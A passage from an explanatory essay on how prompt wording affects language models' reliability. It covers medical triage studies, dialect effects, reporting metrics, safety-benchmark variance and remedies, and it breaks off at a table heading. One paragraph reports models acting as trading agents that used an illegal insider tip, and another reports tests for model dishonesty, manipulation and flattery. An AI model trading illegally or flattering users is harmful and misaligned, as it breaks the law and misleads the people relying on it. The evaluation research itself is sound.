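Patients also make typing errors, write in capitals and exaggerate. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit medical forum in nine ways. A program added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, changed or removed the patient's gender and rewrote messages in uncertain or dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised on whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed a test or other resource.

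The researchers also sent the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the variation in those answers from the results. After this correction, typos changed the advice about managing at home in 7.0% of cases, extra spaces in 6.4%, uncertain language in 9.8% and dramatic language in 12.9%. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less often, in 3.1% of cases with typos and 0.9% with extra spaces.

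Some of these changes were dangerous. With dramatic language, the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home rose by 5.9 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so other answers must have improved. The extra errors don't prove that models respond to odd writing by offering less care, because they would also appear if the models' answers varied more in both directions.

In simulated conversations based on 1,333 exam-style cases, every change lowered diagnostic accuracy, by 7.6 points on average. Writing in capitals lowered it by 8.0 points and swapping the patient's gender by 7.4, which are oddly similar drops for such different changes. Some shared step in preparing the altered cases may have caused part of the loss.

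These researchers had no human answers to the altered messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes answers to altered cases from clinicians as well as models.

Two studies from 2026 reworded medical exam questions. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took particular care to preserve the meaning, because common methods of comparing sentences can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. They wrote ten versions of each of 200 questions and kept those where a program judged that the original and the new version implied each other. A model then refined the selection and a clinical expert audited it. Across 16 open models, medical training did not consistently make a model's answers more or less stable, and a model's confidence poorly predicted whether its answer would stay the same after rewording.

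In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5, generally coped with synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite in newer models, where synonyms hurt performance more than changes in structure did. The choice of synonyms may have contributed to this difference. Alkaeed's method can replace "fever" with "pyrexia", a word few patients would use, and "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (an instrument). Both 2026 studies help readers judge how far to trust exam scores, but they provide little evidence about how patients write.

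### Who has to work harder for a good answer

If a model handles some people's ordinary writing worse than others', those people must put in more effort to get the same answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, most of the changes to the text made advice about seeing a clinician less stable for women than for men, and women more often missed a recommendation they should have received. With extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for female patients. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed every mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed, so women couldn't avoid the problem simply by leaving out their sex.

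The same researchers used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little computer experience. This is a crude substitute, because people writing in a second language are more likely to choose an unusual word or leave out an article, and many native speakers make typos.

*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Canada, tested dialect more directly. It asked three models to rate 1,411 scenarios about sharing a student's information on a five-point scale of acceptability. GPT-4o-mini changed its rating in 30.5% of cases when the scenario was in Indian English and in 41.7% when it was in African American Vernacular English. On average, it rated the same act two-thirds of a point less acceptable in African American Vernacular English and slightly more acceptable in Indian English.

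These figures probably overstate what real speakers experience. Lacalamita calls them an upper bound and makes no claim about how the models would treat real speakers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions itself, and its version in young people's slang called a university librarian a "book guru". Smaller changes that followed fixed grammatical rules, such as dropping "is" from "the student is performing poorly", altered between 7% and 13% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Some of that 7–13% may be due to chance, since the thesis measured how much identical runs varied only for a separate task, recommending films.

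Translating the scenarios and instructions into Chinese changed 51% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings. A native speaker evaluated the translations, so this result is more trustworthy than the dialect results. It suggests that switching to their first language may not solve the problem for people with limited English.

Training can widen such gaps. Lacalamita describes research by Ryan and colleagues on models that had to work out what speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English wanted. Training on human preferences improved performance overall, but it helped American English most, and the gap between the varieties grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. To correct for this, a user would have to know about the gap and write in a different variety of English.

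More realistic rewordings would make such comparisons more convincing. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents AUGMENT, a method that bases rewordings on how people write. It uses linguistic rules to control each change, then checks that the result follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds realistic. On a test of social bias and on MMLU, these controlled rewordings revealed systematic weaknesses that unrestricted rewording had hidden, perhaps because mixing many kinds of change lets their effects cancel out. AUGMENT is cheaper than recruiting people, but its rewordings can't show what a person would have forgotten to mention.

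There is less evidence on education, and user tests could help provide more. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, medical knowledge and experience with language models, and other testers could do the same. But a sample that mirrors the population contains few people from any small group. If a tenth of the 600 responses for one chatbot came from people with limited English, their success rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. To detect a smaller disadvantage, testers would have to recruit far more of them than their share of the population would provide.

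## Choosing what an evaluation should report

Testers who have measured how a model copes with different wordings still have to decide which number to publish. Suppose a model fails on 2% of clearly worded requests and 12% of hurried ones. Someone who writes clearly 90% of the time will meet failures on 3% of requests:

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

Someone who writes clearly only 30% of the time will see the model fail 9% of the time. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a success rate of 98%, 97%, 91% or 88% for the same model. Which figure is useful depends on the reader.

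| Reader | What they want to know | Figure they need | Failures in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | How often the model will fail people who write as they do | The average over realistic wordings, weighted by how often such people use them | 3% or 9% |
| A deployer who can tune the prompt | How well the model can do with a good prompt | The best wording | 2% |
| Anyone for whom one failure would be grave | How badly an ordinary request could go | The worst realistic wording | 12% |

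### Average, best and worst

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose a metric for its intended use instead of looking for one that suits everybody. For developers presenting a new model, they recommend the average score over many wordings, because it shows how well the model performs when the wording varies. A deployer who puts each customer's text inside a fixed template needs only one template that works, so for that use they recommend the best score. They advise deployers to confirm the choice on new examples, since a template can score highest partly by luck.

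The metric can change which model looks best. In one set of tests, models based on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as models based on Google's T5 with the best instructions, but worse on average because they did badly with many of the others. A benchmark's wording can also make a model look better than it usually is. With the original instructions, the model Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of ten word puzzles.

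For a product that handles many tasks, such as a general chatbot, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a single score that combines the best result, $M$, with the average, $A$:

$$M\,(1-(M-A))$$

The second factor penalises a model whose average is far below its best. A model with a best of 90% and an average of 60% gets 0.63, while a steadier model with 75% and 70% gets 0.71. But a model with a best of 95% and the same 70% average also gets 0.71, although it does much better than the steadier model with a good prompt. Publishing both the best and the average shows the difference and takes hardly any more space.

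Their average also weights every wording equally. In the example with clear and hurried requests, this average would give a failure rate of 7%, which is wrong for both people.

None of these metrics shows how the model does on the worst wording. A good average doesn't help a patient with bleeding around the brain if the model fails on that patient's description of the headache. But chance alone can make some wordings look better or worse than others. Suppose 50 wordings are equally good, each succeeding on 90% of runs, and a tester runs each one 20 times. The best wording will almost certainly score 100%, and there is about a nine in ten chance that the worst will score 75% or less. Retesting the apparent best and worst wordings on new runs shows whether the difference was due to chance.

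Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers including Rabanser, responds to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a system that fails rarely but disastrously may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone.

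### Why safety testers look for the best case

Testers have good reason to report a model's best performance when they are looking for dangerous abilities. Someone determined to get a model's help with building a weapon can rewrite a prompt hundreds of times, while a test with one clumsy prompt might miss the ability. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means searching for the prompts and settings that produce the model's best performance.

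Suppose a model carries out a harmful request on 5% of independent attempts. Someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be all they need. If the model has the same success rate on a harmless task, an ordinary user who asks once has a 95% chance of failing.

The most detailed public instructions come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance divides the test questions into three sets. Evaluators first try out ideas on a few questions, typically two to five. They then tune the prompts and settings on a larger set, usually 70–80% of the questions, and record what each change did. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and don't look at them until the tuning is over. According to the guidance,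 tuning on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

Testing the winning prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it shows whether it works on new questions, but not whether anyone else would write that prompt. The score is fair for a deployer who will build the prompt into a product, but misleading for people who will type their own. A company that quotes it as everyday reliability shifts risk to those people, who will trust the product too much without knowing how often it fails on ordinary wordings.

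The Network considers elicitation important in tests of everyday reliability too, as long as the results reflect how the model would perform in practice. That is reasonable, because a chatbot's hidden instructions and settings are part of the product, and testing it with bad ones would make it look worse than it is. A sensible rule would be to tune whatever the deployer controls and leave the users' messages as they are.

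### Reliability for a particular user

Because reliability depends on who uses a model and what they count as a failure, Zhao splits the operational profile into what people ask and how they put it. Let $P_u(d)$ be how often people in group $u$ make request $d$, and $K_u(x\mid d)$ how often they put that request in wording $x$. With $f(x)$ again as the failure rate, the group's overall failure rate is

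$$\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,f(x)$$

Two people can therefore get different results because they ask for different things, or because they word the same request differently. Zhao illustrates the first case with earlier research in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its reliability for a given person would depend on the mix of the two kinds they ask. In the second case, one person writes clearly and another writes in a hurry, and a benchmark with one wording per question can't detect the difference in their results.

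Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a set procedure to decide whether the learner is fit to drive. Many benchmarks are more like tests for finding faults, because they use hard questions chosen to expose weaknesses.

The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Likewise, a developer could fix a model's answers to 100 strange phrasings and help users less than by fixing its answers to one phrasing that thousands of people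 type every day.

Tests that concentrate on difficult wordings can still produce an everyday estimate if the tester corrects for how common those wordings are, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a tester sends the model 500 clear requests and 500 hurried ones, and it fails on 10 and 60 of them. Clear requests make up half of the test but 90% of the first person's use, so each failure on a clear request counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each failure on a hurried one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times:

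$$\frac{10\times 1.8 + 60\times 0.2}{1000} = 3\%$$

For the person who writes clearly 30% of the time, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4 and the result is 9%. One test can therefore serve both people, as long as the tester publishes the two failure rates separately. But weighting can't make up for wordings the tester left out.

A useful claim also has to include its uncertainty. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will accept an assistant for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The tests suggest a rate of 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the company doesn't yet have enough evidence to accept the assistant. Even if the tests found no serious failures, the company would need 119 independent conversations to support the claim. Any later change to the model, the hidden instructions, the customers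 or the scoring method could require a new assessment.

Zhao presents this as a research programme and acknowledges that nobody has validated it as a whole. The weights may be the hardest part, because privacy limits what a company can learn about how its customers write, and small groups supply few examples. When there is too little data, Zhao recommends giving a cautious limit or stating that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

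A company could also misuse the argument by blaming the hurried writer for the 9%. Under Zhao's approach, the assessor names the intended users before testing. A company that sells a chatbot to the general public knows that many of its customers will be in a hurry, so a test using only clear requests would not assess the product for those customers.

### Tests of what models tend to do

Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Such a claim is weak if another reasonable version of the tests would have given the opposite result.

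*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three small open models on five benchmarks that cover truthfulness, social bias, hateful language and needless refusals. It varied the instructions, sampling randomness, number of worked examples in the prompt and scoring method, using only settings with a basis in existing practice. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, changing these settings could produce all six possible rankings of the three models.

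To measure how contested each comparison was, they counted the combinations of settings in which model A beat model B, $N_+$, and those in which B beat A, $N_-$. With $n$ combinations in total, the share that goes against the majority is

$$\frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{n}$$

A value of 0 means that one model never loses, and the maximum is 0.5. On TruthfulQA, one pair of models had a value of 0.479, meaning that the model that won less often still won in 23 of the 48 combinations. Much of this variation came from the scoring. When the researchers counted only written answers, the highest value for any pair fell to 0.361. When they scored only by the probabilities of the permitted options, the order of the three models never changed.

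The choice of software mattered too. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran nominally the same tests on one model in three widely used evaluation packages, and the scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on a test of social bias. The packages were scoring different things under the same name. The researchers conclude that when one model is said to be safer than another, the claim describes the test settings as well as the models. They tested models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't show how often published rankings of leading models would change.

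In another experiment, researchers cast seven models as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy and gave them an illegal tip about a merger. They wrote 36 versions of the scenario with different names, formatting or wording, and ran each one 300 times. The Claude and GPT models refused to trade on the tip. The other four often traded, at rates that varied widely between versions. Changing only the company's name raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 43% to 88%. With 300 runs, the standard error is about three points, so chance can't explain that gap. Some of the complete rewrites also changed small facts, such as the size of a loss, but the company's name should not have mattered.

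These four models broke the law more often in the original, published version than on average across the altered ones. Testing only the original would have exaggerated the problem, and testing only a milder version could have missed it. A bank considering such an agent would need to know the worst rate as well as the average.

Results are much harder to interpret when testers can do only a few runs. In a five-day training project in 2026, a small team tested 14 models for dishonesty, manipulation and flattery, with 26 variations of each prompt. They used only two or three base prompts per test and sent each variation four times. With four yes-or-no results, the standard error can be as high as 25 percentage points. The team found no clear link between a model's capability and its sensitivity, and no kind of rewording that mattered in every test.

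Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently made the models more flattering, although that arguably changes what the user is asking. In the flattery test, rewording a prompt also changed nearly all the models' results more than repeating it unchanged did. Wording therefore seems to affect flattery, but the data are too noisy to show how much.

### A checklist for reports

A report on a model's everyday reliability should give readers enough detail to work out what to expect for themselves. The right-hand column shows what such a report might contain for the hypothetical model given clear and hurried requests.

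| What to report | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The intended users and how they word requests | The average depends on both | Office staff, whose requests are 90% clear and 10% hurried in a sample of real messages |
| The number and origin of the wordings | A longer search finds more extreme results | 40 wordings taken from staff messages and fixed before the test |
| The failure rate for each kind of wording | Readers who write differently can calculate their own rate | 2% for clear requests and 12% for hurried ones |
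| The average for the intended users, with its uncertainty | It shows what a typical user can expect | 3%, give or take about 1 point |
| The severity of the failures | Rare failures can still be grave | 1 of the 70 failures could have caused serious harm |
| Any tuning of prompts | A tuned score can overstate everyday performance | The deployer tuned its hidden instructions on separate questions and left users' messages alone |
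| The model version, settings, scoring method and date | Others can repeat the test and see when it is out of date | All listed, with a new test after every update |

Official guidance already covers much of this list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the January 2026 draft that the Princeton researchers commented on, which sets out voluntary practices for people who test language models and agents. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft discusses prompt sensitivity, recognises that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case, and suggests reporting results for individual questions alongside the totals. It also covers how to qualify claims about the results.

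The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers think it should go further and make repeated runs and reworded prompts basic requirements. They also want evaluators to warn readers that higher accuracy doesn't imply higher reliability.

The Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. It also recommends using prompts that resemble real use, running each question several times, and fully recording the model version, provider and settings. However, it doesn't set a minimum number of wordings or cover how to interpret the results.

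The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less specific. According to the Network, an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that a test result also holds in real conditions. A developer could hardly show this for ordinary users by testing only one polished wording. But a developer testing for dangerous abilities could meet the same requirement with a heavily tuned prompt, since a determined attacker would tune theirs too. Complying with the code therefore doesn't guarantee that a published score describes everyday use.

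NIST is also working on guidance for other kinds of test. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a draft method for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on a first draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with what they would otherwise use. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues measured uplift.

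A checklist can't stop a company from choosing the prompt wordings that suit it. Li, Fan and Zhuang offer a disclosure form but warn that whoever picks the settings can game it. Fixing the wordings and the main statistic before the test makes this harder, and the Network regards such advance registration as best practice.

### The cost of testing many wordings

The obvious objection to testing many wordings is the cost. A benchmark with 1,000 questions needs 1,000 answers with one wording and one run, but 500,000 with 100 wordings and five runs of each. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on only 100 examples to save money, and they left OpenAI's models out of their main comparison partly because the full set of tests would have cost thousands of dollars on GPT-4 alone. The Network treats it as an open question what evaluators with small budgets should prioritise.

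Averaging over wordings need not require more answers than testing one wording. The tester can give each question a single wording, drawn at random in proportion to how often people use it. The test still needs only 1,000 answers, but its average now reflects the whole range of wordings.

Estimating how much scores vary from one wording to another takes more runs, though far fewer than 500,000. A statistical model can fill in combinations that nobody has tested. In a simple version, the probability $p_{wq}$ that the model answers question $q$ correctly with wording $w$ depends on how well the wording works, $a_w$, and how hard the question is, $b_q$:

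$$\log\frac{p_{wq}}{1-p_{wq}} = a_w - b_q$$

Testing 100 wordings on 1,000 questions gives 100,000 combinations but only 1,100 unknown numbers, one for each wording and one for each question, so a modest random sample of the combinations can be enough to estimate them. PromptEval, a method published in 2024, builds on this idea to estimate the distribution of scores across wordings, including the low scores that an average doesn't show.

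In a separate NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a related family of statistical models to estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the results. NIST tested the approach on data from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The simple formula assumes that a good wording helps equally with every question. This assumption fails in the earlier example with ten questions and five wordings, where each wording led to wrong answers on a different pair of questions. The formula would correctly rate all five wordings as equally good, but it would not show that every question was answered wrongly under one of them. Testers who need the worst case for a serious request, such as one about a sudden headache, still have to send many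 wordings of that request, each many times. They can limit the work by doing this only where a failure would be grave. Fifty such requests, with 20 wordings each and 20 runs of each wording, would require 20,000 answers.

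## Reducing sensitivity and what it costs

What developers, deployers and users can do about prompt sensitivity depends partly on where it comes from.

### Causes inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states, and those from the last layer determine the score of every possible next token. If a model responded only to meaning, the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning should become more alike from layer to layer. Something similar happens in image classifiers, where the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object become more alike before the classifier outputs a label.

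Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found the opposite in small language models. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. They linked this distance to the answer with an approximate inequality:

$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert g\rVert \times \lVert \Delta h\rVert$$

Here $\Delta\log p$ is the change in the log probability of the correct next token, $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two hidden states, and $g$ measures how much a small change in the hidden state alters that log probability. The answers can differ more when the hidden states are further apart.

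The inequality only sets an upper limit, so a large distance allows the answers to differ but doesn't force them to. The approximation also works best for small distances. The numbers inside such models tend to grow from layer to layer anyway, which may explain part of the increase. Liu and Chu found more direct evidence by forcing the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced prompt sensitivity.

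Models also seem to give too much weight to shared words. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites research by Aissi and colleagues showing that hidden states group prompts more by shared words than by meaning. Such a model might place "patient has chest pain" closer to "patient denies chest pain" than to "my chest hurts". In one of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden states further than changes in spacing and punctuation, which moved them further than synonyms. A typing error can split a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, even if a human reader hardly notices it.

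Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's hidden states, so only OpenAI could find out whether they explain the migraine advice.

### Training on many wordings

The most direct remedy is to show a model many wordings of each task during training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. Each dataset had several prompt templates written by people. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the words matched those of the correct answer.

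After training on one template per dataset, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.210 with the worst test templates. Training on many templates, with a single template in each batch of examples, raised this to 0.363. Qwen3-0.6B's worst score rose from 0.308 to 0.449. The larger models gained less, and several methods lowered the worst score on Llama3.1-8B. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance.

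Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two more elaborate methods. One adds a penalty to the usual training error when the model's predictions for two wordings disagree:

$$\text{total error} = \text{usual error} + \lambda \times \text{disagreement}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how heavily disagreement counts. The other method rewards the model for producing similar hidden states for equivalent prompts and distinct ones for different requests. Both methods mostly did no better than mixing wordings, because what the models learned carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks. In Sadrieh's thesis, the disagreement penalty gave the best results of any method on Llama3.1-8B but did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models, so a developer couldn't rely on it to improve results.

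Sadrieh then tried rewarding similar hidden states at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. On two small models, measured similarity rose to 0.61, from 0.21 on one and 0.08 on the other. The answers did not become steadier, and one model's score fell by 4.4 points. Similar hidden states may therefore accompany steady answers without causing them. Forcing the states to be identical, as Liu and Chu did, isn't a practical alternative because it requires knowing in advance which prompts are equivalent.

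### When wordings pull in different directions

Developers might hope to find the few wordings that cause trouble and train the model on those. Sadrieh's results suggest that this would miss much of the problem, because a wording that works badly for one example often works well for another. To measure this, the thesis compares the gap between the best and worst templates on a whole dataset with the average gap on a single example:

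$$1-\frac{\text{gap on the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap on a single example}}$$

In the earlier test of ten questions with five wordings, the overall gap is 0 and the gap on every question is 1, so the result is 100%. Across Sadrieh's four models, the average was 54%, so more than half of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. A comparison of overall scores would miss that variability. The share was 15% on a sentence-completion test, where a few templates did badly on everything, but it exceeded 70% on some other tests. It was also lower in larger models, falling from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one. Because the measure uses only the best and worst templates, an example where one of 15 answers differs from the rest counts as much as one where the answers split evenly.

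Sadrieh looked for the cause in training, which repeatedly updates each parameter to make the correct answer more likely. When Sadrieh calculated these updates separately for each wording, the updates for at least two wordings went in opposite directions on 57% of Llama3.2-1B's parameters. Ordinary training averages the updates, and these conflicts reduced their overall size by about a fifth.

If five wordings pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the parameters. The figure in Sadrieh's experiment was 57%, so the wordings also agreed a good deal. The conflicts were most common in the early layers, and Sadrieh suspects that later layers depend less on the exact form of the text.

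The thesis introduces two ways to merge conflicting updates. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest fifth of each wording's updates, then, for each parameter, averages only the updates in the direction with the larger total. If three wordings give a parameter updates of +3, +2 and −4, the positive total is larger (5 against 4), so the merged update is +2.5. A plain average would be about +0.3. Prompt-DARE works the same way but discards updates at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

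On the two smallest models, merging nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same example. It also gave Qwen3-0.6B its best accuracy but lowered Llama3.2-1B's. Sadrieh fine-tuned all the parameters of these two models. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computing, and the advantage of merging disappeared. The lowest variance for these larger models was still under 0.03, compared with about 0.06 for the small models with merging, so model size mattered more than the training method.

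Steadier answers were not always better. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama3.2-1B had been especially unstable after ordinary training on many wordings. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but at least one of those answers was wrong. A model's score on the variance measure can even improve when this happens, because the measure leaves out examples that the model gets wrong under every wording.

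Developers do this kind of training once per model. Merging also takes extra memory to store a separate set of updates for each wording. All these experiments used small models and short-answer tasks, without reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. So they can't show how much steadier the same methods would make a leading model.

### Fixed templates and automatic rewriting

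A deployer often can't retrain the model, but it can put each request into whichever template performs best in tests. However, the two small models in Sadrieh's study had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets, so a deployer that changes models should test again. A fixed template also doesn't control how users word their requests.

Deployers that need one of a few fixed answers can also correct for a prompt's bias through calibration. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative. The deployer first sends the prompt with "N/A" in place of a review, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 70%, although there is nothing to judge. If a real review then gets 60% for "positive", dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. The deployer needs access to the model's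 probabilities and, as Sadrieh notes, has to repeat the calibration for each new setting.

Another option is to have a model rewrite each request before answering it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features of prompts that give steady results. They had a Google model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts with the originals. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus answered them all, and xAI's Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between versions of an instruction when their average was higher. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since scores averaging close to 100 have little room to vary. Some variants were deliberately vague or full of irrelevant text, so the study covers more than rewording.

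The instructions with high, steady scores contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". The researchers built a rewriter that adds both and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task. On coding requests, it lowered the standard deviation of the scores by 40.7%. Variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, therefore fell by about 65%, although the paper describes the 40.7% as the reduction in variance.

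That score measured how closely the words of an answer matched a reference answer, which is a poor test of whether code works. Grok's scores show a similar pattern, though. Their standard deviation fell by 40.4% and their average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. Average scores also rose for mathematics, logic puzzles and format conversion. They fell from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health questions, while the standard deviation roughly halved.

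Xie and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile for health questions, because predictable answers matter more there than style. They would be right if rewriting removed the most dangerous answers, but the averages and standard deviations don't show whether it did. A model's scores are also weak evidence of medical safety.

The rewriter can also make answers more consistent by adding details the user didn't specify. In the researchers' example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request for QuickSort, one of many sorting methods. Few users would mind that, but a rewriter that changed "terrible headache" to "tension headache" would introduce a diagnosis before the model had seen the original message. A deployer could show users the rewritten request and let them correct it, but someone without medical knowledge might not notice the mistake.

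### Combining several answers

A deployer can also send several wordings of each request and take the most common answer. If each of five wordings has a probability $p$ of getting the right answer, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

When $p$ is 80%, the majority is right about 94% of the time. When $p$ is 40% and all the wrong answers are the same, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. In the example with ten questions and five wordings, each question is answered correctly under four of the five wordings, so a vote would raise the score from 80% to 100%. Voting would not have helped the six models that chose walking to the car wash in every phrasing.

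Voting across five wordings of a prompt requires generating the rewordings and five answers for every request. The deployer either pays for this or charges customers more, and customers may also have to wait longer. Long answers, such as travel plans, rarely match closely enough for a vote, so another model would have to combine them and could introduce new mistakes. A triage service might do better to follow the most urgent of the five recommendations, though it would then send more people to a doctor unnecessarily.

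The sensitivity returns as soon as the deployer stops paying for any of these measures, because the model itself hasn't changed.

### What users can do themselves

Users can rephrase a question, compare the answers and check anything important elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors under two wordings are independent. The two answers agree 68% of the time, and about 94% of the matching answers are right. When the answers disagree, the user knows that one is wrong but not which one.

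In practice, different wordings often produce the same error, so agreement between answers is less reassuring than this calculation suggests. Rephrasing also can't supply missing information. The participant with the headache could have described the pain in five different ways without mentioning that it began suddenly.

### Asking questions and inferring intent

A chatbot that asks whether the pain began suddenly solves that problem, because the user only has to recognise the answer. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, some participants added symptoms after a model asked about them.

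But every question takes the user's time. Let $f_0$ be the chance of a bad answer without a question and $f_1$ the chance with one. If a bad answer costs the user $L$ and the question costs $c$, asking is worthwhile when

$$(f_0-f_1)\,L > c$$

Suppose a user needs 20 seconds to answer a chatbot's clarifying question and a minute to redo a disappointing birthday poem. If asking lowers the chance of disappointment from 30% to 10%, it saves 12 seconds on average but takes 20, so the chatbot should write the poem without asking. When a haemorrhage is possible, even a small reduction in the chance of a wrong answer is worth far more than 20 seconds.

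A chatbot that asked a clarifying question before answering each of 30 requests a day would take ten minutes of the user's day. People might also start answering carelessly, even when the question is important. In an emergency, waiting for a reply can be dangerous, so the chatbot should give urgent advice first and ask afterwards.

Clarifying questions help mainly with underspecified prompts. If a message already contains everything a competent reader needs, as the hedged message about painful swallowing did, the model has to respond properly to that information. The decision to ask may also depend on wording, so two people with the same symptoms could get different questions.

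Models can avoid asking some questions by inferring what a person wants. OpenAI states this aim in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that models need to go beyond interpreting their specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. The new version is organised around five values. OpenAI calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The emphasis has changed since 2023, when OpenAI warned users in its prompting guide that its models couldn't read their minds.

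A new subsection of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. A travel assistant that remembers a user's nationality wouldn't need to ask for it before explaining the visa rules. The user gives up some privacy for this convenience, because the company has to keep the information.

Inferring intent can also go too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it but should leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance for ambiguous requests as covering the possible meanings in one answer where the model can, and asking for clarification as needed. Covering the meanings in one answer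 would often be quicker than asking first, and it would let the user see where the model was unsure, whereas a silent guess is harder to notice and correct.

Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is how often to interrupt someone with a question. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully follow the updated Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for, but not of how its models respond to an unclear request today.

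### Who pays for each remedy

| Remedy | Who acts | Who pays | How often | What it leaves unsolved |
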